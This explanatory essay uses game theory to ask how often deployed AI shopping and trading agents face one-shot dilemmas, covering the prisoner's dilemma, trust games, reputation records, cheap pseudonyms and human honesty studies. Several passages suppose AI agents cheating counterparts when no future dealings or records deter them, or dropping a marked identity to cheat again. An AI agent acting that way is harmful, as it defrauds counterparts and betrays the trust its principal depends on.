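# How often deployed AI agents face one-shot strategic encounters

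## What makes an encounter one-shot

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, for a person or firm called its principal. The other party to a dealing is its counterpart. By November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), agents could make purchases, send emails and run code, and the counterpart can be an agent too. Whether the two will deal honestly depends partly on whether they will meet again. Researchers in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on that problem since about 1950, mostly with people in mind.

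### Two games

Suppose two shopping agents meet, one with money to spend and the other with an hour of computing time to sell. They have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to hand over its side of the bargain or keep it.

Suppose each principal values the other side's holding twice as much as its own. If its own holding is worth 1, an honest swap leaves each side with 2, and if neither hands anything over, each keeps 1. If only one side hands over its holding, it is left with nothing and the other side has both holdings, worth 3. The table lists the first agent's payoff first.

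| | Second agent hands over | Second agent holds on |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent hands over** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent holds on** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models. Handing over is cooperation and holding on is defection. The game is named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts each of two suspects to confess, but trade has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of two people who each prefer the other's cap, and says that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

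An agent gets one unit more by defecting, whatever its counterpart does. If the counterpart hands over, holding on brings 3 and handing over brings 2. If the counterpart holds on, holding on brings 1 and handing over brings 0. The agent therefore doesn't need to guess what the other will do, or even know the other's payoffs. Two agents that both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by handing over. A situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma.

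The argument assumes that one agent's choice has no bearing on the other's. This assumption is less secure when both agents run on the same model, since each has reason to expect the other to reason as it does. Perrault and Wilder (2026) note in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that theories of rational choice disagree about exactly when an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself.

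Most purchases are less symmetrical than this swap because one side usually goes first. The trust game, from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), models this. A first mover sends some money to a second mover, the experimenters triple it, and the second mover decides how much to send back. *Reciprocal Motives* explains that if both players were purely self-interested, the second mover would keep everything and the first mover, expecting this, would send nothing.

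Tewolde and colleagues use a simplified version in which both players choose at the same time. If the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. If the first declines to invest, each gets 4 if the second chose to keep, while the first gets 6 and the second gets 2 if the second chose to share. The second player does better by keeping in both cases (20 against 10, or 4 against 2). The first player does better by investing if the second shares (10 against 6), but by declining if the second keeps (4 against 0). The first player therefore declines only after working out that the second will keep.

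In the prisoner's dilemma, both parties need a reason to cooperate, whereas in a trust game where the buyer pays first, only the buyer needs some assurance about the other party.

### Three cases and four tests

In the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not always defect. John Nash, who commented on their draft, pointed out that the experiment left open whether defection was the rational choice in a one-shot version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

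Nash had seen that a linked series of games is a different game from a single round. If the shopping agents expect to trade again next week, one that cheats today may lose next week's trade. Game theorists call cooperation based on this prospect direct reciprocity. Cooperation can also survive among strangers if each carries a record of past conduct, because an agent that cheats one counterpart may then lose the cooperation of others. This is indirect reciprocity, and it requires that later counterparts can see enough of the record and that the player expects to deal with someone again. Tewolde and colleagues test the two separately. In one set-up a model faces the same co-player every round, and in the other it gets a new co-player each round, together with that player's history. The payoffs determine how long a future or how good a record cooperation requires.

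In the remaining case, neither holds. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) defines an anonymous one-shot interaction as one with no future interactions and no consequences for reputation. It adds that anonymity has two separate effects in experiments: it keeps third parties from responding to what a player did, and it keeps the partners from recognising each other later. Online, anonymity often has only one of these effects. A seller who knows a buyer only as an account number can still refuse that account next time, even if no other seller ever hears of what the buyer did.

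Markets also have courts and refunds, so the definition needs one more clause, and it needs something to be at stake. An encounter is genuinely one-shot if it passes four tests:

1. At least one party gains by defecting.
2. The two parties do not deal with each other again.
3. No record of what they did reaches later counterparts.
4. Nothing outside the encounter, such as the law, a refund or a deposit, takes the gain away.

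An encounter that passes only the second test is one-shot in the plain sense. The distinction matters because most evidence on how often parties meet again is relevant only to that test.

Tipping at a restaurant abroad meets all four conditions. The traveller could keep the money, will never see the waiter again, has nobody around who knows them, and breaks no law by leaving nothing. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (Krasnow and Delton, 2016) goes through the example in much the same way. Many people tip anyway, which is a puzzle about people but doesn't change the structure of the encounter. Berg and colleagues had to create the same conditions in their experiment. They ruled out reputation from repeated play, contracts made in advance and threats of punishment, and ran the game once under a double-blind procedure that kept every decision anonymous (EconPort, *Trust, reciprocity,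 and social history*).

An encounter can easily fail one of the tests. Two agents that must agree on a file format may never meet again, but neither gains by picking one the other cannot read, so they face no dilemma. A card payment to an unknown shop fails the fourth test if the bank will reverse the charge.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, observe that exchange is a prisoner's dilemma in which one side moves first when no impartial police or courts enforce the quality of the goods. Even where there is a law, Aleatha Parker-Wood writes in a post included in Schneier (2013), *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, legal punishment helps only if someone can catch the offender and the penalty exceeds the gain. Both are less likely when the offender can hide in a large population.

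AI agents seem to face weaker outside enforcement than people do. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) contrasts a conventional trader, who may face liability, contractual sanctions or expulsion from a platform, with an agent operating under an identity that anyone can create and that its controller can abandon with little loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* claims more broadly that the norms, laws and institutions behind human cooperation mostly have no counterpart yet for agents. Both papers argue from how agents are set up and governed, and neither counts how many agents actually operate beyond the reach of a court. It is not obvious that an agent spending a known firm's money through that firm's account does.

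### Who counts as the player

In a single purchase, "the agent" could mean the running copy of the model that did the work, the account or key it used, the principal, the model itself, or the developer that trained it. These last for very different lengths of time. The running copy may start when the principal asks for a pair of shoes and stop when the order goes through, while the account may be years old. The same purchase can therefore be the copy's only transaction, the account's fortieth with that shop, and one of a great many for the model.

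Proposals for labelling agents differ in what the label identifies. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to an instance, such as a single chat session with the model Claude 3. With that label alone, a shop could tell two sessions apart but couldn't tell that both served the same customer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

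An agent can stay the same in one respect and change in another. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada whose underlying model retains nothing between sessions. Ada's values, manner and memories are stored in outside files that the system feeds back to the model, and the design does not depend on which model reads them. A counterpart could deal with Ada twice and find the same name and memories, but be dealing with a different model the second time. In the experiments in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent could carry on an apparently suitable conversation while identifying itself as the underlying model or software rather than as the persona its deployer had set up.

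Incentives depend on who makes a choice and who bears its consequences, and with AI agents these can be different parties. If a running copy of an agent cheats a seller, the copy will be gone by the time the seller closes the account, and the principal will be the one who loses it. If the copy acts faithfully for the principal, the principal's future counts and the encounter is repeated in the game-theoretic sense. If the copy cares only about its current task, the seller can't deter it by threatening to refuse future business. Perrault and Wilder raise this possibility. They note that agents can branch into several copies and may have no unique continuation, and that repetition will do less for cooperation if an agent doesn't care about the reputation of its successors. They present this only as a possibility and caution that current models' behaviour in this area changes with how the task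 is framed.

The reverse mismatch can also occur, when a long-lived owner uses short-lived accounts. In the market that Gatta and colleagues model, the controller of an agent that sells a service can cheat its customers, drop the name and return under a new one. Customers see a new seller each time, although the controller is playing the same game repeatedly. Where a new name is easy to get and a good reputation is quick to rebuild, repetition does little to discipline the controller, because customers cannot connect one encounter with the last. Direct reciprocity requires a persistent identity, meaning a name, account or key that stays with a party across encounters and that the other side can recognise.

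### Three ways of counting

Even with the player fixed, the frequency of one-shot encounters depends on whether it is measured by counterparts, encounters or value. Suppose an agent makes 80 purchases of $1 each from one supplier, and one $50 purchase from each of 20 other sellers it never uses again. Those 20 sellers account for 95% of its counterparts (20 of 21), 20% of its encounters (20 of 100 purchases) and 93% of its spending ($1,000 of $1,080).

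All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a study that reports only one can't substitute for the others. The share by pairs is the proportion of relationships in which the parties meet only once. The share by encounters is the chance that a randomly chosen purchase comes from such a relationship, which makes it the natural figure for describing what an agent faces on an ordinary day. The share by value is closest to what a dishonest seller could take, and is probably the most useful starting point for a principal deciding how much protection to pay for.

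The figures are also upper bounds on genuinely one-shot dealing, since some of the 20 sellers may have ratings or offer refunds. And they depend on what counts as a player. If the principal starts a new copy of the model for every order, and each copy counts as a separate player, all 100 purchases are one-shot on every measure.

Delton and colleagues point out that an interaction becomes one-shot only in retrospect, when something such as a death rules out another. A log that ends in June will wrongly list an encounter with a seller as one-shot if the agent goes back to that seller in July. The parties also had to guess whether they would meet again when they chose how to act, so a count of who did meet again measures something slightly different from what they expected.

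### Whether one-shot dilemmas are rare

Some writers on decision theory hold that true one-shot dilemmas hardly ever occur in life because too many conditions have to hold at once. At least one condition nearly always fails, they say, because the parties might meet again or because someone is reluctant to betray an honest person. Delton and colleagues argue more carefully that the chance of another encounter is never zero while both parties live, and that hunter-gatherer life was full of repeat encounters that often continued for decades.

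They also argue that a small chance of meeting again can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In their simulations, cooperating gave the partner three times what the cooperator gave up. Half of all pairs met only once, and players had to judge from imperfect cues which kind of pair they were in. Players who concluded that an encounter was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. When repeated pairings lasted ten rounds on average, players evolved to cooperate in 96% of the encounters they believed to be one-shot, because they lost much less by cooperating once with someone they would never meet again than by defecting and missing a whole series of good trades.

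Fehr and Henrich call the contrast between pure one-shot and repeated interactions a "false dichotomy". They think what matters is whether the chance of meeting again is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the threshold is 70%, a pair with an even chance of meeting again has the same reason to defect as a pair that never will. Impatience has the same effect as a short future. Nash had already noted that a fixed chance of the game ending is equivalent to a fixed discount on later payoffs. Parker-Wood gives the example of a chief executive who can make enough in one go to retire, and so no longer needs future dealings, however many are on offer.

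Fehr and Henrich also dispute the history. During a severe drought in 1952, seven San groups in the Kalahari converged on a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory and were unlikely to use again. Some trading partnerships among the !Kung, a people of the same region, stretched over an area with up to 14,000 inhabitants, far more than anyone could know. This is decent evidence that foragers met strangers when it mattered. It shows how many people a forager might have met and how high the stakes could be, which bears on the shares by pairs and by value. Delton and colleagues instead stress the number of repeat dealings, which bears on the share by encounters. The two descriptions can both be true of the same forager, just as 95% and 20% were both true of the same agent.

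The two sides agree more on theory than they seem to, since both make the choice depend on the chance of meeting again and the value of a continued relationship. But the first view is less reassuring for AI agents than for people. The simulations assume that partners recognise each other when they meet again, and an agent whose controller can easily change its name can prevent this. How much weight an agent gives to the future is also less certain than it usually is for people. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists how an agent discounts later rewards, and whether it assumes that reputation will matter, among the properties that researchers should measure. An agent that gave no weight to anything after its current task would face a one-shot dilemma whenever it could gain by cheating, even if it had ordered from the same supplier many times.

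## When future dealings or records make cooperation pay

Game theory gives an exact threshold for how likely two parties must be to meet again before cheating stops being worthwhile. Similar conditions exist for strangers, but they include more requirements, some of which are harder to satisfy than the original threshold.

### Two parties who keep meeting

Textbooks label the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by their roles. In the shopping agents' swap, T (temptation) is the payoff of 3 for cheating an honest counterpart, R (reward) is the 2 each agent gets from an honest swap, and P (punishment) is the 1 each gets when both keep what they have. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability.

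Suppose both agents play a strategy called grim trigger: hand over every time until the other side holds on once, then hold on forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets R now, R again if there is a next round, and so on. The expected total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation pays when the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

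δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1/2. At that value, an agent expects one more round on average. If it cheats, it gains one unit now and loses one unit in that round by missing the swap.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, uses another form of the condition:

T − R ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P)

The left side is the gain from cheating today. On the right, δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of later rounds and R − P is the loss in each of them. If today's deal is ten times the usual size, cheating gains 10, so the agent must expect at least ten more ordinary rounds for cooperation to pay, which requires δ to be at least 0.91. A supplier that has been honest over many small orders may still have good reason to cheat on a large one.

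In the trust game, the condition applies only to the second player, the seller. With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs of 20 for keeping everything, 10 for sharing and 4 once trust has broken down, the seller's estimate of the probability that the buyer will return must exceed (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 0.625.

An agent that has a 90% chance of meeting its counterpart again, but values the next payoff at half of today's, has an effective discount factor (δ) of 0.45 and should defect. Meeting in several markets at once doesn't by itself make cooperation easier to sustain. Wolitzky describes a 1990 result by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston that when the games are identical and everyone sees everything, an agent that cheats will do so in every market at once, so the gain and the punishment grow in proportion and the threshold doesn't change.

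No punishment in this game is harsher than grim trigger, so below the threshold no strategy can keep both sides cooperating in every round. Above it, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each agent expects the other to defect whatever happens, defecting is the best reply at any δ. More generally, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players who observe each other's actions can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on it. Agents therefore need something outside the formula, such as a shared convention, to settle on cooperation.

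### A last round that both sides know

Suppose the two agents know that they will trade exactly ten times, because the buyer's contract then expires. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both hold on to what they have. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will affect the tenth, and they hold on in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every round before it, and it would apply even if there were a thousand rounds. It fails when the agents don't know which round is the last, because any round might be followed by another.

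The argument depends on each side being sure that the other will reason this way to the end. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite work by David Kreps and colleagues showing that a few atypical players can change the possible outcomes dramatically. Even a small chance that the counterpart simply returns cooperation for cooperation can make it worthwhile to keep trading honestly until near the end of a long series.

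A more practical problem arises when only the seller knows it is about to leave, because it can cheat in its final deal and the buyer gets no warning. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players never know when they will leave. They mention one remedy from Steven Tadelis, letting a departing seller quietly sell its name so that it still has a reason to protect the record behind that name. An AI agent with a fixed budget may know more exactly than a shopkeeper when its last deal will be, but its principal will be buying again tomorrow and may have no last round.

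### Strangers with records

Now let the agent meet a new counterpart every round. In this setting δ is the chance that it trades again with anybody who can see its record. Suppose that each defection enters the record with probability q, and that every later counterpart defects against an agent with a mark on its record. Cheating once still gains T − R, but the agent now loses R − P per round only if the record catches it. Honesty pays when:

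T − R ≤ q × δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P)

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 this becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Chance that a defection is recorded (q) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Later dealings the agent must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |

An agent that plans to keep cheating until it is caught faces the same threshold as one that cheats once. A perfect record thus gives strangers the same incentive to cooperate as a pair that keeps meeting, and a long future can offset an unreliable record. But a fixed monitoring budget covers a smaller share of agents as a market grows. If an operator can check 100 randomly chosen agents per round, q is 0.1 in a market of 1,000 agents and 0.01 in a market of 10,000.

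Wrongly marking honest agents does more damage than missing defections. If the record also marks an honest agent by mistake with probability e in each round, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + q − 2e), as long as the agent's counterparts are in good standing. The error counts twice because it narrows the difference between how the record treats cheats and honest agents, and also makes a clean record less valuable, since the agent may lose it anyway. A system that catches 10% of defections and wrongly marks 5% of honest dealings raises the threshold to 1, where no finite future is long enough.

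A record can support cooperation only if someone reads it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a population in which the same two players rarely meet again. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can give up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's public score by one and refusing lowers it by one, and donors can use the recipient's score to decide whether to help. They show that cooperation requires the probability of knowing the other player's score to exceed c/b.

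A rough calculation gives the same threshold. Let k be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Over a long life, a player that always helps earns b − c for each pair of turns, one as recipient and one as donor. A player that never helps loses nothing as donor and still receives b from every donor that doesn't know its score, for an average of (1 − k)b. Helping does better only if k is greater than c/b. In the swap, an agent that hands over loses 1 and its counterpart gains 2, so handing over does better only if more than half of all counterparts know the agent's record.

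Patience can make up for a low q, the chance that cheating is recorded, but not for a low k, the share of counterparts who check the record. An agent with a record of cheating loses something in every later round if all its counterparts check. But if fewer than half check, it earns more by cheating the others than by being honest, and a longer future only prolongs that advantage. In a market of AI agents, a complete record of misconduct that few agents check could therefore be less useful than a patchy one that every agent checks.

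A few dealings can be enough to sustain cooperation when helpers lose much less than recipients gain. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players who each had 2.5 turns per generation on average, with helpers losing one-tenth of what recipients gained. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was to help anyone whose score was not negative. The result was less stable when offspring occasionally adopted a random new strategy. Players that helped everyone gradually replaced those that checked scores, which let defectors back in until score-checkers returned and drove them out.

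### Judging those who punish

Scores of this kind don't distinguish between refusing to deal with a known cheat and refusing to deal with anyone else, so an agent that turns away a cheat lowers its own score, and others may then refuse to deal with that agent. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an alternative from Robert Sugden called standing. Players start in good standing and lose it if they fail to help someone else in good standing, but not if they turn away someone in bad standing.

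To apply this rule, an observer needs to know what a player did and to whom. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* calls these first-order and second-order information, and lists three main norms that use both. The norms differ in how they judge a player that meets someone with a bad reputation. Under simple standing, the player keeps a good reputation whether it helps or refuses. Stern judging gives it a good reputation only if it refuses, and shunning gives it a bad one in both cases.

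Wolitzky explains why a record of actions alone works poorly in the prisoner's dilemma. If the record shows only what an agent did, the future reward for cooperating has to be the same whoever the counterpart was. To make an agent cooperate with honest counterparts, that reward must exceed what it would gain by cheating them (3 − 2 = 1 in the swap). To make it willing to defect against cheats, the reward must be smaller than what it saves by handing nothing over to them (1 − 0 = 1). Both limits are 1, so no reward meets both conditions. With other payoffs there may be a gap between the limits, but cooperation is still fragile. A record that includes what the counterpart did removes the problem, and it still works when players occasionally make mistakes.

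Cooperation is often easier to sustain in markets because an agent can decline to trade. An agent gains nothing by refusing an honest counterpart, so nobody needs to work out whether a refusal was a justified punishment or an attempt to exploit someone. Wolitzky reports that if players can exit like this, records of actions alone are enough to support cooperation. It therefore matters whether an AI agent can leave a deal before it has committed anything.

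A more detailed record can undermine cooperation. In a lending model by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas, also in Wolitzky's survey, lenders see the exact dates of a borrower's recent defaults. A lender has no reason to refuse a borrower whose last default is about to drop off the record. This effectively shortens the record by one period, and repeating the argument shortens it to nothing. If lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted during the time the record covers, cooperation returns.

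### Populations without records

In principle, a population can sustain cooperation without records. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that does so even though each member knows only its own experience. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that players who cannot recognise one another can also sustain cooperation, and that they need not be extremely patient.

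Both rely on defection spreading from player to player. Each player cooperates until it meets a defector, then defects against everyone. In the round after the first defection there are two defectors, the cheat and its victim, who will probably turn two more players. The number roughly doubles each round, so it takes about ten doublings to reach a population of 1,000 and twenty to reach a million. Eventually other players defect against the agent that cheated first, and the prospect of this deters it from cheating.

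A patient victim of defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting in turn would hasten a collapse that hurts it as well. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder, for example by having everyone restart cooperation after a public random signal. His version also survives a few mistakes.

This kind of cooperation breaks down if even one player always defects. Ellison pointed this out himself, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a much more general result in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. Suppose each player has a small, independent chance of being a committed defector, who defects whatever the incentives. If an ordinary player starts to imitate these defectors, the population looks exactly as if it had one more of them. In a large population, 101 committed defectors are about as likely as 100, so the other players cannot tell that anything unusual has happened,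 and the imitator goes almost unpunished. In equilibrium, an ordinary player must therefore earn nearly as much as a committed defector. But committed defectors always earn more than ordinary players, unless the ordinary players almost always defect too.

Their proof bounds how much cooperation can survive. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one agent in a hundred committed to defecting, the remaining agents can cooperate in at most about 50% of rounds in a population of 1,000, about 16% in a population of 10,000 and about 1.6% in a population of a million. These limits hold no matter how patient the agents are.

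Recognising counterparts helps if the same pairs meet often. Each agent can then play grim trigger separately against every other agent, so committed defectors spoil only their own relationships. This works only if an agent expects many more dealings than there are agents in the market, whereas the infection strategy needed the number of expected dealings to be large only relative to the logarithm of the number of agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, find that visible identities help larger groups little, and that communities may do better by splitting into smaller ones, even though they lose some trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, reach a similar result for voluntary contributions to a public good, even where players can pay rewards to particular individuals.

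Cooperation is hard to sustain here because agents have too little information. Each round, an agent learns only what its current counterpart did, while the number of agents it would need to track grows with the market. Wolitzky notes that gossip can make cooperation possible again under fairly weak conditions, if matched players can tell each other what they think of everyone else. These results are therefore strong evidence against relying on personal experience in a large open market, but much weaker evidence against relying on shared records. Committed defectors need not be irrational. An agent with a bug that stops it from paying would have the same effect, and it would be surprising if a market of a million agents contained none.

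### Starting again under a new name

All of this assumes that a mark stays with whoever earned it. If the controller of an agent can drop a marked name and register another, the penalty for cheating cannot exceed the cost of starting again. Write F for the price of a new name and D for what a newcomer loses because established parties treat it worse than each other. Honesty then also requires:

T − R ≤ q × δ × (F + D)

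If agents can change names freely and newcomers are treated like everyone else, a cheater loses nothing by starting again under a new name, so cheating is advantageous however long the future is. If only one defection in ten is detected, the loss from starting again must be more than ten times the gain from cheating to deter it.

Friedman and Resnick modeled this in a whole community. Their payoffs are those of the swap with 1 subtracted from each, and newcomers replace a fraction α of the players every round. Everyone can see the full history of every name. When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round, and nearly all play is cooperative. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer.

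One alternative is to treat newcomers well but have all players defect forever once anyone has defected, which deters anyone from defecting first. A single accidental defection would then end cooperation permanently. A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players in a large population have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to discourage players from starting over under a new name.

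Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better than the one with dues. Over a lifetime, each player loses to dues about half of what one honest swap is worth over no swap. That loss is small for a player that stays for hundreds of rounds, but it averages about 5% of the value of cooperation per round when a tenth of the players leave each round, and 14% when a quarter do. In a market where agents take a new identity every few tasks, the loss would be at the high end of this range.

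Partners who can leave each other face much the same problem. In a model that Wolitzky sets out, either side can end a partnership and at once find a new partner who knows nothing of the past. If partners cooperate from the start, cooperation cannot last, because a player could cheat each partner in turn. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two rounds of mutual defection at the start of each partnership are enough to prevent this, provided the chance of surviving to another round is at least about 0.62. A moderate share of committed defectors can also help sustain cooperation, because, as Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray showed, the risk of meeting one makes players more reluctant to abandon an honest partner.

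A community can charge for names instead of making newcomers accept worse treatment at first, and the money needn't be wasted. But a fee large enough to deter a rich participant from switching names may shut out a poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without learning what it is, so participants can stay anonymous but can't shed a bad record. The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell people apart. An AI agent can be copied at will, so the limit would have to apply to the person or firm behind it.

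### What an observer would have to measure

The rate of meeting again is the chance that one dealing is followed by another, and a pooled average can badly misstate it. The agent that bought 80 times from one supplier and once from each of 20 other sellers followed 79 of its 100 purchases with another from the same seller. This suggests a continuation probability of 0.79, well above 1/2. But the figure is about 0.99 for the supplier and zero for the other sellers, so a fifth of the purchases were from sellers the agent never used again. An observer would need separate rates for each kind of relationship, based on what the parties could have known at the time. Where records exist, the observer also needs the chance that an agent deals again with anyone who can see those records.

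To measure how visible records are, researchers need to know at least how often misconduct is recorded and how often counterparts check the record before they deal. The number of reviews on a platform does not show either. It would also help to know how often honest agents are wrongly recorded as misbehaving and whether records show who provoked whom.

A new identity can be expensive even when the account is free to open, if new sellers must offer discounts for months before buyers trust them. The observer should compare this whole cost, not just the registration fee, with the gain from one defection, since a cost that deters cheating on a $5 purchase may be too small to deter it on a $5,000 one.

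The share of committed defectors is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. In a market with weak incentives, they look the same as agents that cheat because they gain from it. The two behave differently only where the other three quantities already make honesty the better strategy. An agent that still defects there, against a regular counterpart and under a name it cannot easily replace, is a good candidate for a committed defector. Market size also matters, because 1% of a million agents does far more damage to anonymous cooperation than 1% of a thousand.

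## How people behave with strangers they will not meet again

Many people cooperate with strangers they will meet only once, both in laboratories and outside them, even when they leave no record and face no penalty. Under the conditions in the last section, two self-interested people in that position should both defect. How many people cooperate depends a good deal on who is watching and what the other side can find out.

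### What laboratory anonymity removes

In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. Krasnow and Delton note that dictators are often generous, even though the two interact anonymously and only once. In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) pooled 511 American experiments on social dilemmas from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants, and found that cooperation rose slightly over the period.

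Most subjects in such experiments are students, and experienced traders might be more selfish. *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2005) tested this at sports card shows. Dealers played sellers and their customers played buyers, with a divider hiding each group from the other. A buyer offered a price between $5 and $80 and asked for a certain quality. The seller then chose the quality to deliver, and better quality cost the seller more. A purely selfish seller would always deliver the lowest quality, so a buyer who foresaw this would offer $5. On average, buyers offered $28.40 and sellers delivered a quality of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

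Each buyer in that session met five different sellers in turn. In a one-round variant with different payoffs, only 9 of 27 observations matched the selfish prediction. Sellers returned about $1.10 in extra value for each extra dollar a buyer offered, a pattern economists call gift exchange.

Anonymity in laboratory experiments removes the shared future and the record that the last section relied on. Participants usually can't complain or go to court either, since a seller who delivers poor quality has broken no rule of the game. These encounters therefore seem to meet all four tests of a one-shot encounter.

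But List's sellers knew that he, as the experimenter, could see the quality they chose. He suggests that some of their generosity may have come from concern for how they looked to him, or simply from the artificial setting. Double-blind procedures like the one in Berg and colleagues' trust game are meant to solve this problem, but List doubts that they eliminate it completely and thinks they may introduce biases of their own.

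Field experiments have the opposite weakness. People who don't know they are being studied have no experimenter to impress, but they may meet the other party again, be watched by colleagues, or break a law.

### Honesty with little to fear

In an experiment reported in *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant told an employee at the counter that the wallet had been lying in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name or asking for a receipt. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45.

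Employees wrote to the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. When the researchers collected a sample of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still inside.

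An employee handed a lost wallet is in something close to a one-shot encounter. The employee could gain by keeping the money, would probably never meet the owner, and had signed nothing. But coworkers might have seen the wallet arrive, and the law might have required its return. Cohn and colleagues therefore compared reporting rates with and without security cameras or other people present, and under different American state laws on lost property. None of these factors explained much of the money's effect on reporting rates.

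The rates are an imperfect measure of honesty for two reasons. The employees were at work, and looking after lost property may have been part of their job. Also, 60% of the empty wallets went unreported even though nobody could profit from keeping one, so some of the people who did not report the full ones were probably just busy. The rates also ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, which makes it hard to speak of a general human level of honesty.

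Tipping through an app involves less money but more encounters. In *The Drivers of Social Preferences*, Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues (2019) studied more than 40 million Uber rides, where passengers decide on a tip in private. Passengers tipped on more than 15% of trips. Nearly 60% of them never tipped, and about 1% always did. Their choice resembles the traveller's tip in the first section, except that the person being tipped isn't watching.

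In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues hired 446 people for a one-time task and varied whether their work earned anything for the employer as well as for themselves. The workers put in substantially more effort when the employer gained too, although they had no prospect of being hired again. The size of the employer's gain made little difference, which suggests that the workers were following a norm or enjoyed helping, rather than weighing the employer's welfare.

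None of these studies involves enough money to change anyone's life. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examines larger stakes, using the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants who had not met before the show secretly chose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The median jackpot was £4,300 and the largest was £100,150. In about half of the episodes, the jackpot exceeded three months of median British earnings.

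Of 574 finalists, 52.8% chose to split the jackpot, which is close to the usual rate in laboratory experiments. Since about half of counterparts split, stealing earned half the jackpot on average and splitting earned a quarter. At the median jackpot, splitting therefore cost a contestant more than £1,000 on average. Cooperation was highest for the smallest jackpots, perhaps because a few hundred pounds seemed trivial on a show that could pay out tens of thousands. It fell as jackpots grew, then levelled off at around 45% for medium and large ones.

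The show fails the third test, because anyone who dealt with a contestant later might have watched the episode. It isn't clear how this affects contestants' choices. Van den Assem and colleagues point out that a contestant may not want to look like a jerk on national television, but may not want to look like a sucker either. Generosity is also cheaper on the show than in the shopping agents' swap, because a contestant who expects the other to steal will get nothing either way and can appear nice without giving up any money.

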